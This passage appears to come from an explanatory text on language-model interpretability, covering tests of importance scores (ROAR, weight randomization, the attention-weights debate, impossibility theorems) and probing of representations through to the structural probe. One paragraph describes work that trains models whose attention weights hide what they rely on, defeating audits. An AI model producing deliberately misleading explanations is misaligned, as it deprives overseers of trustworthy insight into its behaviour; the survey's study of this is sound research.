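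Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem in 2019 with a test called ROAR. They remove the highest-scoring parts of every example, train a new model on what remains and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on such inputs, unfamiliarity no longer explains the drop. But the new model may use different information from the original. If the answer appears twice in every text and the original model used only the first statement, the new one can learn to use the second. Its accuracy then stays high, and the first statement looks unimportant even though the original model depended on it. Retraining therefore shifts the test toward measuring which information the task requires, rather than which information the original model used.

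*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a way to test importance scores on the same model that makes the predictions. During fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), the researchers replace a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a mask token, so that the finished model can handle missing words. Masking the most important words differs from masking at random, so for each importance method they also run a statistical check on whether the masked inputs still resemble those the model trained on. On a few datasets, fully masked inputs failed the check, which the researchers attribute to the check having very few fully masked examples to learn from. The main drawback is that the method requires access to training, so it cannot test a finished model without training it further.

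### Randomizing the weights

Another test leaves the input alone and damages the model. If a score depends on what a model has learned, it should change when the learned weights are gone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of one layer after another with random values, starting at the output, and compared each new map of pixel importance with the original. In another experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

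Plain gradients changed substantially in both experiments. Guided Backprop, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without using a trained model.

The integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image's shapes appear in the map regardless of what the model computes. Someone judging the maps by eye could have mistaken them for real explanations.

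Passing the test is weak evidence that a method describes the model correctly, since even a formula that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would pass. Failing it is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the experiment with several objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and with models trained to recognize only one of them. Guided Backprop and plain gradients then both passed. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different for a random network. When an image contains only one object, a good explanation may be hard to distinguish from an outline of that object.

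### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers disagreed publicly about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The weights look like importance scores because the model itself computes one for each word, and they add up to one.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which transformers later replaced. These networks read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then weights these vectors, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the predictions, they should agree with other importance scores, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

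Attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, its correlation with gradients was about 0.4 for sentences from movie reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Its correlation with leave-one-out scores was similar or lower on these texts, although gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better.

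Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. They kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found very different ones. In one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" gave the same prediction. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as hospital notes that showed a patient had diabetes, where a few words seem to be enough to determine the answer.

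When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the agreement was weak because the recurrent network mixes information across words. The vector at "was" can contain information from the whole review, so a weight on that vector is not simply a weight on the word. Transformers also mix information across words, starting in the first layer.

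Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights independently of the parameters that compute them, so the resulting weights might be ones the model would never produce. They also found that on three classification tasks, a model with equal, frozen attention weights did about as well as one that learned them. A model barely needs attention on such tasks, so we should expect changing the weights to make little difference.

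Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that the second model's weights differed less from the original weights than those Jain and Wallace had found, and that a simple network performed better when guided by the original weights than by the second model's. Attention weights therefore carry some information about which words matter, even where other weights would give the same prediction.

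Attention weights can also be made to mislead. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trains models whose own attention weights hide what the models rely on, which avoids the objection that the weights are artificial. People found these weights more believable than those of Wiegreffe and Pinter's second model. An auditor therefore cannot rely on attention weights when the developer has a reason to hide something. Results also vary by task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a second model failed to produce different weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

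These experiments mostly used models with one attention layer. A current language model has dozens, each with many sets of attention weights, so a researcher first has to decide how to combine them. Good results on one model also don't justify trusting attention weights on another, as the 2024 ContextCite tests on two larger models showed.

### When methods disagree

People who use importance scores often have several methods to choose from and no way to decide between them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 percent said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The study also compared six methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation of less than 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

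Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, and two methods that share a bad baseline can agree and both be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and lets the developer choose how much agreement to aim for. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the model instead of showing which explanation of the original model was correct. The training might produce agreement simply by making the model more linear, since many methods give the same scores for a linear model.

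### A limit on complete scores

Supporters of integrated gradients and Shapley values point to properties such as completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output's change from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores with such properties can be no better than a coin flip for answering some common questions about what happens when one feature changes a little from its present value. Examples include whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, and whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

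A model with one input, x, is enough to see the problem. Take a baseline of 0, an actual input of 1, and two models:

- Model A: f = x
- Model B: f = 3x up to x = 0.5, and f = 2 − x from there on

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so by completeness the score is 1 for both. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, a difference that can't be seen from the score alone. The gradient at the input does distinguish them, since it is +1 for A and −1 for B. Models that behave the same near the input can also get different scores. A third model that matches A near the input but outputs −4 at the baseline gets a score of 5.

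The theorem extends this to models with many features, under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both requirements.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the question is about.
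- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

The proof uses the freedom in the last condition. However a model behaves near the input, there is another model that behaves the same way there but bends differently elsewhere, so that the feature's score takes any value one likes. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model behaves like A or like B near the input. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognizing a B and the specificity the chance of recognizing an A, each for the least favorable model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

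sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves exactly 1.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rule out those cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks. They trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the importance scores with what happened when they varied a feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

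The experiments did not include text, and the theorem is stated for continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values. It does not cover a feature with only two values, such as whether a word is present. Even for such a feature, a complete score can mislead someone who reads it as the effect of deleting the word, as the Shapley value of "good" in "not good" would.

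The theorem does not rule out answering these questions by other means. One can simply run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether a feature can change the output by at least ε when it moves by up to δ, and that the output never changes faster than L times the input. With n randomly chosen values, the chance of detecting such a feature is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40 percent chance of success, so five runs give 92 percent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs. More efficient methods exist, but it remains unclear which questions they are guaranteed to answer.

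### Scores that predict interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from Guide Labs, define faithfulness in a way that takes in many of these complaints. (Adebayo, who led the work on randomized weights, is a co-author.) In their definition, from August 2026, scores are faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, and they have to meet two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict what each intervention does to the output:

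|actual change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

Validity means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs or representations, and ordinary deletion does not meet this condition. Gradients can fail on agreement, because a gradient may not predict the effect of removing a word.

The scores for "not good" show why the definition has to include the set of interventions. Each change below is the original output minus the output after the removal, and the predicted change for removing both words is the sum of their scores.

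| Words removed | Actual change | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | LIME, weight halved per missing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −4 | −4 | −2.5 | −3 |
| "good" | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| both | −2 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Largest error | | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Leave-one-out scores give the exact effect of removing either word alone, and Shapley values give the exact effect of removing both. LIME is never exact, but its largest error is smaller than that of either other method. No pair of scores can keep the errors for all three removals below 1, because the words have a joint effect that a sum of separate scores cannot express. A claim that a method is "faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies which interventions it covers and how much error it allows.

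Poor agreement can also be the fault of the test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) addresses this problem for scores assigned to a model's internal features instead of its input words. On ordinary sentences, a correlation near zero between the scores and the effects of switching features off could mean that the scores are wrong or that the test is too insensitive to detect anything. The researchers therefore build pairs of sentences with a known difference, for example by deleting the only emotional word. They first check that the model's output moves in the expected direction, and only then check whether the scores identify the features that changed.

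Madsen and colleagues argue that developers should train models in a way that makes importance scores valid, because a standard left-to-right model never learns to handle missing words. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring randomly masked tokens, so the mask becomes a familiar signal that information is missing. This extends the idea of masked fine-tuning to all of training. Steerling-8B's importance scores for input tokens come from integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline.

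That choice meets the definition only in part. Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the word. But in training each token is either masked or not, so the model never receives the blends of the two vectors in between. They also define a token's importance as the effect of masking it, and integrated gradients may not match that effect.

The model has a stronger guarantee for its concepts. Just before the output, a module rewrites each representation as a sum of contributions from more than 33,000 labeled concepts, a larger set of unlabeled ones and a remainder. The output scores are sums of the same contributions, so removing one concept at this point changes the scores by exactly the predicted amount.

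Madsen and colleagues measured how well the module detects concepts in new text, how separate the labeled and unlabeled concepts are, how much of the output passes through concepts instead of the remainder, and whether each concept favors related words. All four measures improved as training compute increased a thousandfold. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. But none of the four measures tests whether the scores for input tokens predict the effect of masking those tokens.

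## What can a trained probe read from a model's representations?

Importance scores may show that a model's choice of "sleeps" in "The cat that the dogs chased sleeps" depends on "cat", but they don't show what information about "cat" the vector at "chased" contains. Researchers use probes to look for that information.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the subject's number is decodable at "chased". The usual procedure has five steps:

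1. Collect a few thousand sentence openings of this form, with many different nouns and verbs, and label each one "singular" or "plural" according to its subject.
2. Run the language model on them and save its vector for the last word at every layer. The model's weights stay frozen, since otherwise the training could put the property there.
3. For each layer, train a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
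4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on openings left out of the training.
5. Compare the accuracy across layers and with baselines.

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For a vector of two numbers, h = (0.5, −1), with weights w = (0.2, 2) and b = 0, the sum is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9. This gives a probability of 0.13 for "plural", so the probe predicts "singular". A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers before this step and can find properties that a single weighted sum would miss.

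The choice of sentences matters as much as the choice of classifier. Suppose a probe is trained to detect whether the subject is singular or plural in openings like "The cat near the dogs". If the second noun always has the opposite number from the subject, the probe can score perfectly by detecting the number of the second noun, so the researcher has to vary the two nouns independently. The test openings should also contain nouns that weren't in the training data. Otherwise the probe may only have learned to associate traces of "cat" in the vectors with the label "singular".

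Baselines show how much of the probe's accuracy does not depend on what the model's layers have learned. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, guessing gives 50 percent. A probe on the vector for "chased" before the first layer also gets 50 percent, because that vector contains nothing yet about the other words. A third baseline is the same network with random weights, which mixes information between words without having learned anything about language.

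### Early results

Early probes worked on fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that linear classifiers could extract part of speech, gender, tense and number from these vectors. Researchers then tested whether probes could recover a sentence's length or the words it contained from a vector for the whole sentence. Barez and colleagues write that this work flourished from 2016 to 2019 and produced a large catalogue of decodable properties.

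Tenney and colleagues systematized probing in 2019 with a method called edge probing, which tests for properties of a phrase or a pair of phrases. The probe receives only the vectors for those phrases and predicts a label. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), the sentence begins "I am not sure", the probe receives the vectors for "I" and "sure", and the correct label is "nominal subject". Other tasks include semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether "they" refers to "the followers"). The probe doesn't receive the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses from there must already be in the vectors. Other researchers designed probes for whole grammatical trees.

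In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied edge probing to the layers of BERT. The probes could decode parts of speech earliest, then grammatical structure, names of people and places, semantic roles and finally coreference. Older language software processed text in roughly the same order, with a separate program for each step. The result suggested that BERT had learned a similar division of tasks across its layers through training alone, although the order by itself does not show that later layers build on earlier ones.

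### Why high accuracy is ambiguous

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A probe could learn to tag parts of speech from the raw text, for example, so accurate tagging from a model's representations doesn't by itself show that the model has learned grammar.

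Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. The real task was to label each word in a collection of newspaper text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing a language model has learned about grammar helps predict these tags, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag.

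The representations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two layers that take context into account. These are the results for the first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
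| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the large multilayer probes could memorize random tags almost as well as they predicted real ones, so their 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made memorizing much harder and barely reduced accuracy on real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, mostly did not help.

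On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3 percent accurate, but it scored 93.0 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but was only 89.0 percent accurate. The representations may therefore contain some information about grammatical links in a form that simple probes miss, and choosing a probe for selectivity alone would hide it.

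Selectivity also ranked the layers differently than accuracy did. The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6 on its second and 96.3 on an untrained network, which makes the second layer look barely better than random weights. The probe's selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer, 31.4 on the second and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to find there and is a strong predictor of part of speech.

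Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also noted that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task a strange standard for judging grammar. A further limit is that selectivity measures how well a probe can memorize, which doesn't show whether the probe memorized on the real task.

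### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov kept the idea behind control tasks but replaced accuracy with a measure that includes how hard the property was to learn. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take almost none. But Bob needs the probe as well, so the bits needed to convey it count toward the total, called the description length.

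One way to include the probe's complexity in the code length is to send the labels in portions. Suppose there are eight openings, each with a different subject noun. Alice sends the first two labels without a probe, at one bit each. She and the receiver then train the same probe on those two examples. If the probe gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, each takes 0.32 bits. After retraining on four examples, it might give each of the last four a probability of 0.95, at 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits instead of 8. With random labels, the earlier examples would not help the probe predict the later labels, and the total would stay at about 8 bits. A short code therefore means the probe could learn the property from few examples.

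The other way is to send the probe's weights explicitly, which takes more bits for a more complicated probe. The two versions gave similar results on ELMo. Sending the labels of the newspaper text without any probe would take more than 5 million bits. When the labels were sent in portions, a probe trained on the first contextual layer reduced this to 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones.

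Accuracy was misleading on the context-free word vectors. The probe got 93.7 percent of the real tags and 96.3 percent of the random ones right, but the description length was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the real tags in only two, while description length was shorter for them in all ten.

Voita and Titov also ran the edge-probing tasks on ELMo and on a copy with random weights above the word vectors. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the description length in thousands of bits, again for the version that sends portions:

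| Task | Word vectors only | Random weights, first layer | Trained ELMo, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Grammatical link | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
| Semantic role | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

For parts of speech and grammatical links, ELMo with random weights achieved more than 60 percent of trained ELMo's reduction in code length relative to the word vectors. Much of what probes find in these two tasks therefore comes from mixing in neighboring words, which even an untrained model does. The share was under 10 percent for semantic roles, and for coreference the random weights made the code longer. The evidence that training created the structure is therefore much stronger for semantic roles and coreference.

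### Does a representation contain anything new?

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a representation R holds about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average cross-entropy per label can never be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the property. The best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, which is the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's advice.

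The trouble is that the answer is known in advance. A model computes its representations from the sentence alone, and computation cannot add information about the property. Nor does it lose any, because two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so someone with unlimited time could work out the sentence from them. It follows that

I(T; representations) = I(T; sentence)

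for BERT, for a network with random weights, and even for a scheme that gives every sentence its own serial number. By the same argument, the vector at "chased" contains the subject's number in almost any network that mixes information between words. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines the property, which is a fact about English.

Pimentel and colleagues trained powerful probes in eleven languages on representations from multilingual BERT and from fastText, whose word vectors don't take context into account. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better in all eleven on the type of grammatical link between words, but by at most 12 percent of the initial uncertainty. They concluded that parts of speech are a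 poor test of what a model gains from context, since most words are hardly ambiguous.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" reports that probes for Turkish parts of speech left 0.36 bits of uncertainty when trained on BERT's vectors, compared with 0.23 bits for fastText's. Perfect probes could not produce this result under the paper's theorem, because the word can be recovered from BERT's vector. The paper attributes the result to the difficulty of learning from limited data and calls for a precise definition of "ease of extraction".

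### Information for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, a 2020 paper, supplies such a definition. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. By the standard measure, the message holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation would break the code. For anyone with ordinary means the encrypted message is useless. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers:

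I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss per label that any function in V can achieve. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't contradict the theorem Pimentel and colleagues relied on, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

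In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition to answer the objection. They agree that probing is pointless for estimating mutual information, and conclude that this was never its goal. On this view, the choice of probe is a hypothesis about the form in which a model's representations hold a property. A linear probe that predicts the subject's number at "chased" supports the claim that number is available there as a weighted sum of the representation's components.

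The reply seems right, but it means that every result depends on which probe is chosen. For transformers, there is a good reason to choose a linear one. Attention computes its queries and keys as weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, and the output layer computes the scores for "sleeps" and "sleep" the same way. Information that a linear probe can find is therefore in a form these parts could use, though only an intervention can show that they do.

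Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a better way to handle baselines. Imagine a representation that holds only what the word itself leaves open, for example that "love" is a noun in "love is blind". Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on this representation would do worse than one on plain word vectors, and the usual comparison would suggest that the representation adds nothing. Conditional probing gives the word vector to both probes:

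accuracy with (word vector, representation) − accuracy with (word vector, zeros)

"Conditional probing: measuring usable information beyond a baseline" used linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to measure in bits what a representation adds to the word vector. With the usual comparison between the representation and the word vector, part-of-speech information in RoBERTa faded in the later layers. With conditional probing, the part that depends on context lasted much deeper, and only what the word vector already supplied faded. The pattern across layers didn't change for names and sentiment. A property that seems to belong to the early layers may therefore appear there partly because of word identity, which is a reason for caution about the layer order found in BERT.

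### Predicting the representation from the properties

An ordinary probe also can't show which of two properties matters more in a representation. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a speech model. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. The two tasks have different labels and differ in difficulty, so the higher score doesn't show that the speaker's identity takes up more of the representation.

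Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the model's vectors from a list of known properties. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the properties don't predict. The researchers then remove one group of properties, refit the regression and record how much the error rises. This increase measures only what the removed group explains beyond the remaining properties. In an invented example, if the error is 0.40 with all properties, 0.55 without word meaning and 0.45 without grammar, word meaning contributes 0.15 and grammar 0.05.

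A probe can decode a property that accounts for a negligible part of the representation. In wav2vec2, removing the speaker's identity from the regression raised the error less than removing either the speech sounds or acoustic features such as pitch, even though the speaker had been easier to decode. In a version trained further to recognize speakers, the regression explained almost nothing in the upper layers without the speaker's identity, while removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers.

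Shen and colleagues used the same method on BERT to separate grammar from vocabulary. They represented the words with FastText vectors and the grammar with properties such as part of speech, the type of link to the governing word and the word's depth in the tree. Removing the word vectors raised the error more, but removing the grammatical properties raised it too, so what looks like grammar in BERT's vectors is not merely a by-product of word identity. However, the grammatical group also contained the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives position as input, so some of the increase from removing this group may have little to do with grammar. Shen and colleagues also advise caution in ranking the groups, because the size of a group's contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it.

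### Grammatical or merely probable?

Two studies from 2026 used probes to test whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from probable ones. A sentence's probability often doesn't match its grammaticality. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, and a long grammatical sentence about an unusual event can be far less probable. Some linguists argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot make the distinction.

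Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighboring words. For each of six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's vector at the last token. They then tested the probes on sentences written or collected by linguists, which contain much subtler errors.

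For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence in a closely matched pair higher about 84 percent of the time. The model's own probability, adjusted for length, was higher for the grammatical sentence 78 percent of the time. The gap was wider when the researchers drew one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random from the same test set. The probe ranked these unmatched pairs correctly 76 percent of the time and probability did so about 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50. On subject–verb agreement, the type of error in the running example, the probe was right on 94 percent of matched pairs and 84 percent of unmatched ones, compared with 82 and 61 percent for probability. The probe did worse than probability on some other constructions, such as sentences that leave out a repeated word.

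A probe trained on scrambled text might simply detect anything odd, so Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe was worse than probability at distinguishing these pairs, as it should be if it responds mainly to grammar. Its scores correlated weakly to moderately with probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and test set. The English probe worked to some extent in six other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it ranked 83 percent of unmatched Swedish sentences correctly, compared with 66 percent for probability. On matched Dutch pairs, however, probability did better for all four models tested.

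Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical sentences separately, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence by which way its vector points along that direction. It has so little to fit that it can hardly learn the task by itself. Li and Kim counted the probe as successful on a test set if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points.

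The probe was fitted to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. It succeeded on 13 percent of 67 English test sets for the smallest model and on 94 percent for the largest. Li and Kim also checked when the signal appears in sentences that become ungrammatical at a particular word, such as the last word of "The cat that the dogs chased sleep". Probes detected no signal just before that word but succeeded on many test sets at the word itself. Probes fitted to one type of error often worked on others.

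To rule out the possibility that grammaticality probes relied on probability, researchers fitted them to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong direction and failed on new sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points for any model. The probes separated grammaticality less completely from other properties, such as plausibility and factual truth. They succeeded on 11 percent of tests of those properties, compared with 56 percent of tests of other grammatical errors.

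Together, the two studies are good evidence that larger models have a decodable signal for grammaticality that is not just probability.

### When a probe fails on new data

The grammaticality probes are persuasive largely because they worked on sentences unlike their training data. Many probing studies test only on held-out examples from the same dataset as the training examples, so the probe can rely on accidental patterns in that dataset.

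Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, demonstrate the problem using probes for language proficiency. They gathered 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections in seven languages, each graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, and merged the two C levels. They trained linear and multilayer probes on the representations of seven models and measured agreement with the grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

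On held-out essays from the same nine collections, the probes' average agreement was 0.587. Leaving a whole collection out of training and testing on it lowered agreement to 0.379, a drop of about 35 percent. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Larger models and more flexible probes didn't solve the problem.

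The uneven mix of grades across the collections may explain this. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 were graded A2 or B1, while in one English collection only one of the 488 essays was graded below B1. A probe that recognizes the language or the essay topic can therefore guess the grade fairly well without detecting anything about the writer's skill, but this stops working on a new collection.

The models may still have a general representation of proficiency despite the drop, because the collections also differ in how they assigned grades. Some averaged the scores of three raters, one converted pairwise rankings into grades, and another used the level of the student's course. Even a probe that had found real proficiency would disagree with some grades, because the same grade means different things in different collections. The baseline's agreement also fell by a quarter, so part of the drop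 probably comes from the harder test.

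## How does a structural probe recover a sentence's grammatical tree?

The probes in the previous section mostly predict one label at a time, such as a word's part of speech or a writer's proficiency. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether the vectors for a sentence's words encode its whole grammatical tree as distances.

### The tree and its distances

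In a dependency tree, every word depends on another word, its head, except the root, which is usually the main verb. In "The cat that the dogs chased sleeps", the root is "sleeps", and "cat" depends on it as its subject. "Chased" depends on "cat" because the relative clause describes the cat. "Dogs" and "that" depend on "chased" as its subject and object, and each "the" depends on the noun after it. The seven words therefore have six links.

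The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. For the four main words, the distances are:

| | sleeps | cat | chased | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dogs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

"Chased" comes right before "sleeps" in the sentence but is two links away in the tree. Linking every pair of words at distance 1 redraws the tree, so a researcher can look for the distances in a model's vectors instead of the tree itself. Hewitt and Manning add that tree distance would explain how a model gets agreement right, since a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any attractor.

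### The probe

A model's vectors hold much besides grammar, so the distances between the raw vectors need not match the tree. The hypothesis is that there is a single linear map B, the same for every sentence, after which they do:

tree distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

h_i and h_j are the representations of the two words, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If B turns the difference between the representations of "dogs" and "sleeps" into (1, 1, 0.5), the squared length is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The tree distance is 3, so the error is 0.75.

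Training adjusts B to make such errors small across thousands of sentences with known trees:

minimize over B: Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over pairs i, j | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

The absolute value keeps predicted distances that are too long from canceling out others that are too short. Dividing by n², where n is the number of words, keeps long sentences from dominating the training loss, since the number of word pairs grows with the square of the length.

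Distances do not show which of two linked words is the head. For this, Hewitt and Manning train a second probe, with its own B, to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root:

depth of word i ≈ ‖B h_i‖²

"Sleeps" has depth 0, "cat" 1, "chased" 2 and "dogs" 3. In any linked pair, the word with the smaller depth is the head.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and they left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, found a mathematical one. Put the four main words at corners of a cube:

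- sleeps: (0, 0, 0)
- cat: (1, 0, 0)
- chased: (1, 1, 0)
- dogs: (1, 1, 1)

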